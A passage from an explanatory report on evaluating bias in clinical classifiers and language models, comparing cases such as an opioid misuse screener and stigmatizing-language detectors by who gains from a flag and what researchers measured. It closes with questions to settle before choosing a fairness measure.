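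The same change removed a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving inadequately. That could discourage separate thresholds by race, the simplest remedy for the original opioid screener's missed cases. A hospital might reasonably fear that correcting the gap this way now carries more legal risk than leaving it. It could still look for the gap and try remedies that do not sort patients by race, such as better labels, or a lower threshold for everyone followed by an interview.

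### The cases compared

The cases differ in who gains from a flag, and that difference partly explains what the researchers measured.

| Case | Who gains from a flag | What researchers measured | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid misuse screener | The patient if it brings treatment, but not if it brings suspicion | Missed cases and mistaken flags by race | What readers of the flag came to believe |
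| Epilepsy surgery alerts | The patient | Scores by race and income, and referrals | Which unflagged patients needed surgery |
| Depression detectors | The patient, if a clinic offers help | Accuracy by race | Offers of help, and any change in a group's standing |
| Model trained on hospital notes | Nobody yet, since no hospital used its classifiers | Error gaps on 57 tasks, and associations with gender | Associations with race across many sentences, and any effect on care |
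| Stigmatizing-language detectors | The patient described, if someone corrects the note | How often the wording appears in each group's notes | In the largest study, the detector's accuracy by race |
| Experiments on wording | No flag in most of them | Readers' attitudes and choice of treatment | The care of real patients |
| Identity swaps in language models | Depends on whether the patient needs the scan, referral or priority | Changes in recommendations | Differences between real groups' notes, and the burden of unneeded care |

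When a flag leads to a definite service, researchers counted who would get it and paid little attention to what the flag implies about the patient. Studies of wording counted words and seldom checked what medication or surgery the patients received. The main exception is the experiments with trainees, some of which recorded both attitudes and treatment choices in the same people, although the patients were fictional. *Hurtful Words* also looked for both allocative and representational harm, but its association scores covered only gender.

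### Questions to settle before choosing a measure

1. What happens to a patient after a flag, and would the patient want it? The answer decides whether missed cases or mistaken flags matter more. The opioid screener can bring help or suspicion, so it needs both counts.
2. Can a patient get the same service without a flag? If doctors refer most patients anyway, a recall gap overstates the loss, and the evaluator should compare who finally received care.
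3. Does the label record need, or only what past patients received? With a proxy label, equal recall can hide unequal care, so the evaluator needs a chart review of the kind that the epilepsy alerts still lack.
4. Who reads the output, and how long does it stay in the record? If staff see it, error rates cannot settle whether it lowers anyone's standing. Someone has to ask the readers what they concluded about the patient, and ask patients what they think of the wording.
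5. How does the evaluator know each patient's group, and how many patients are in the smallest one? A gap based on a dozen cases may be chance, and an average over a "mixed" group may describe none of its members.
6. How large a gap would lead the hospital to change something, and what would it change? Settling this before the results arrive makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome number, or to pick the measure on which the classifier happens to look fair.
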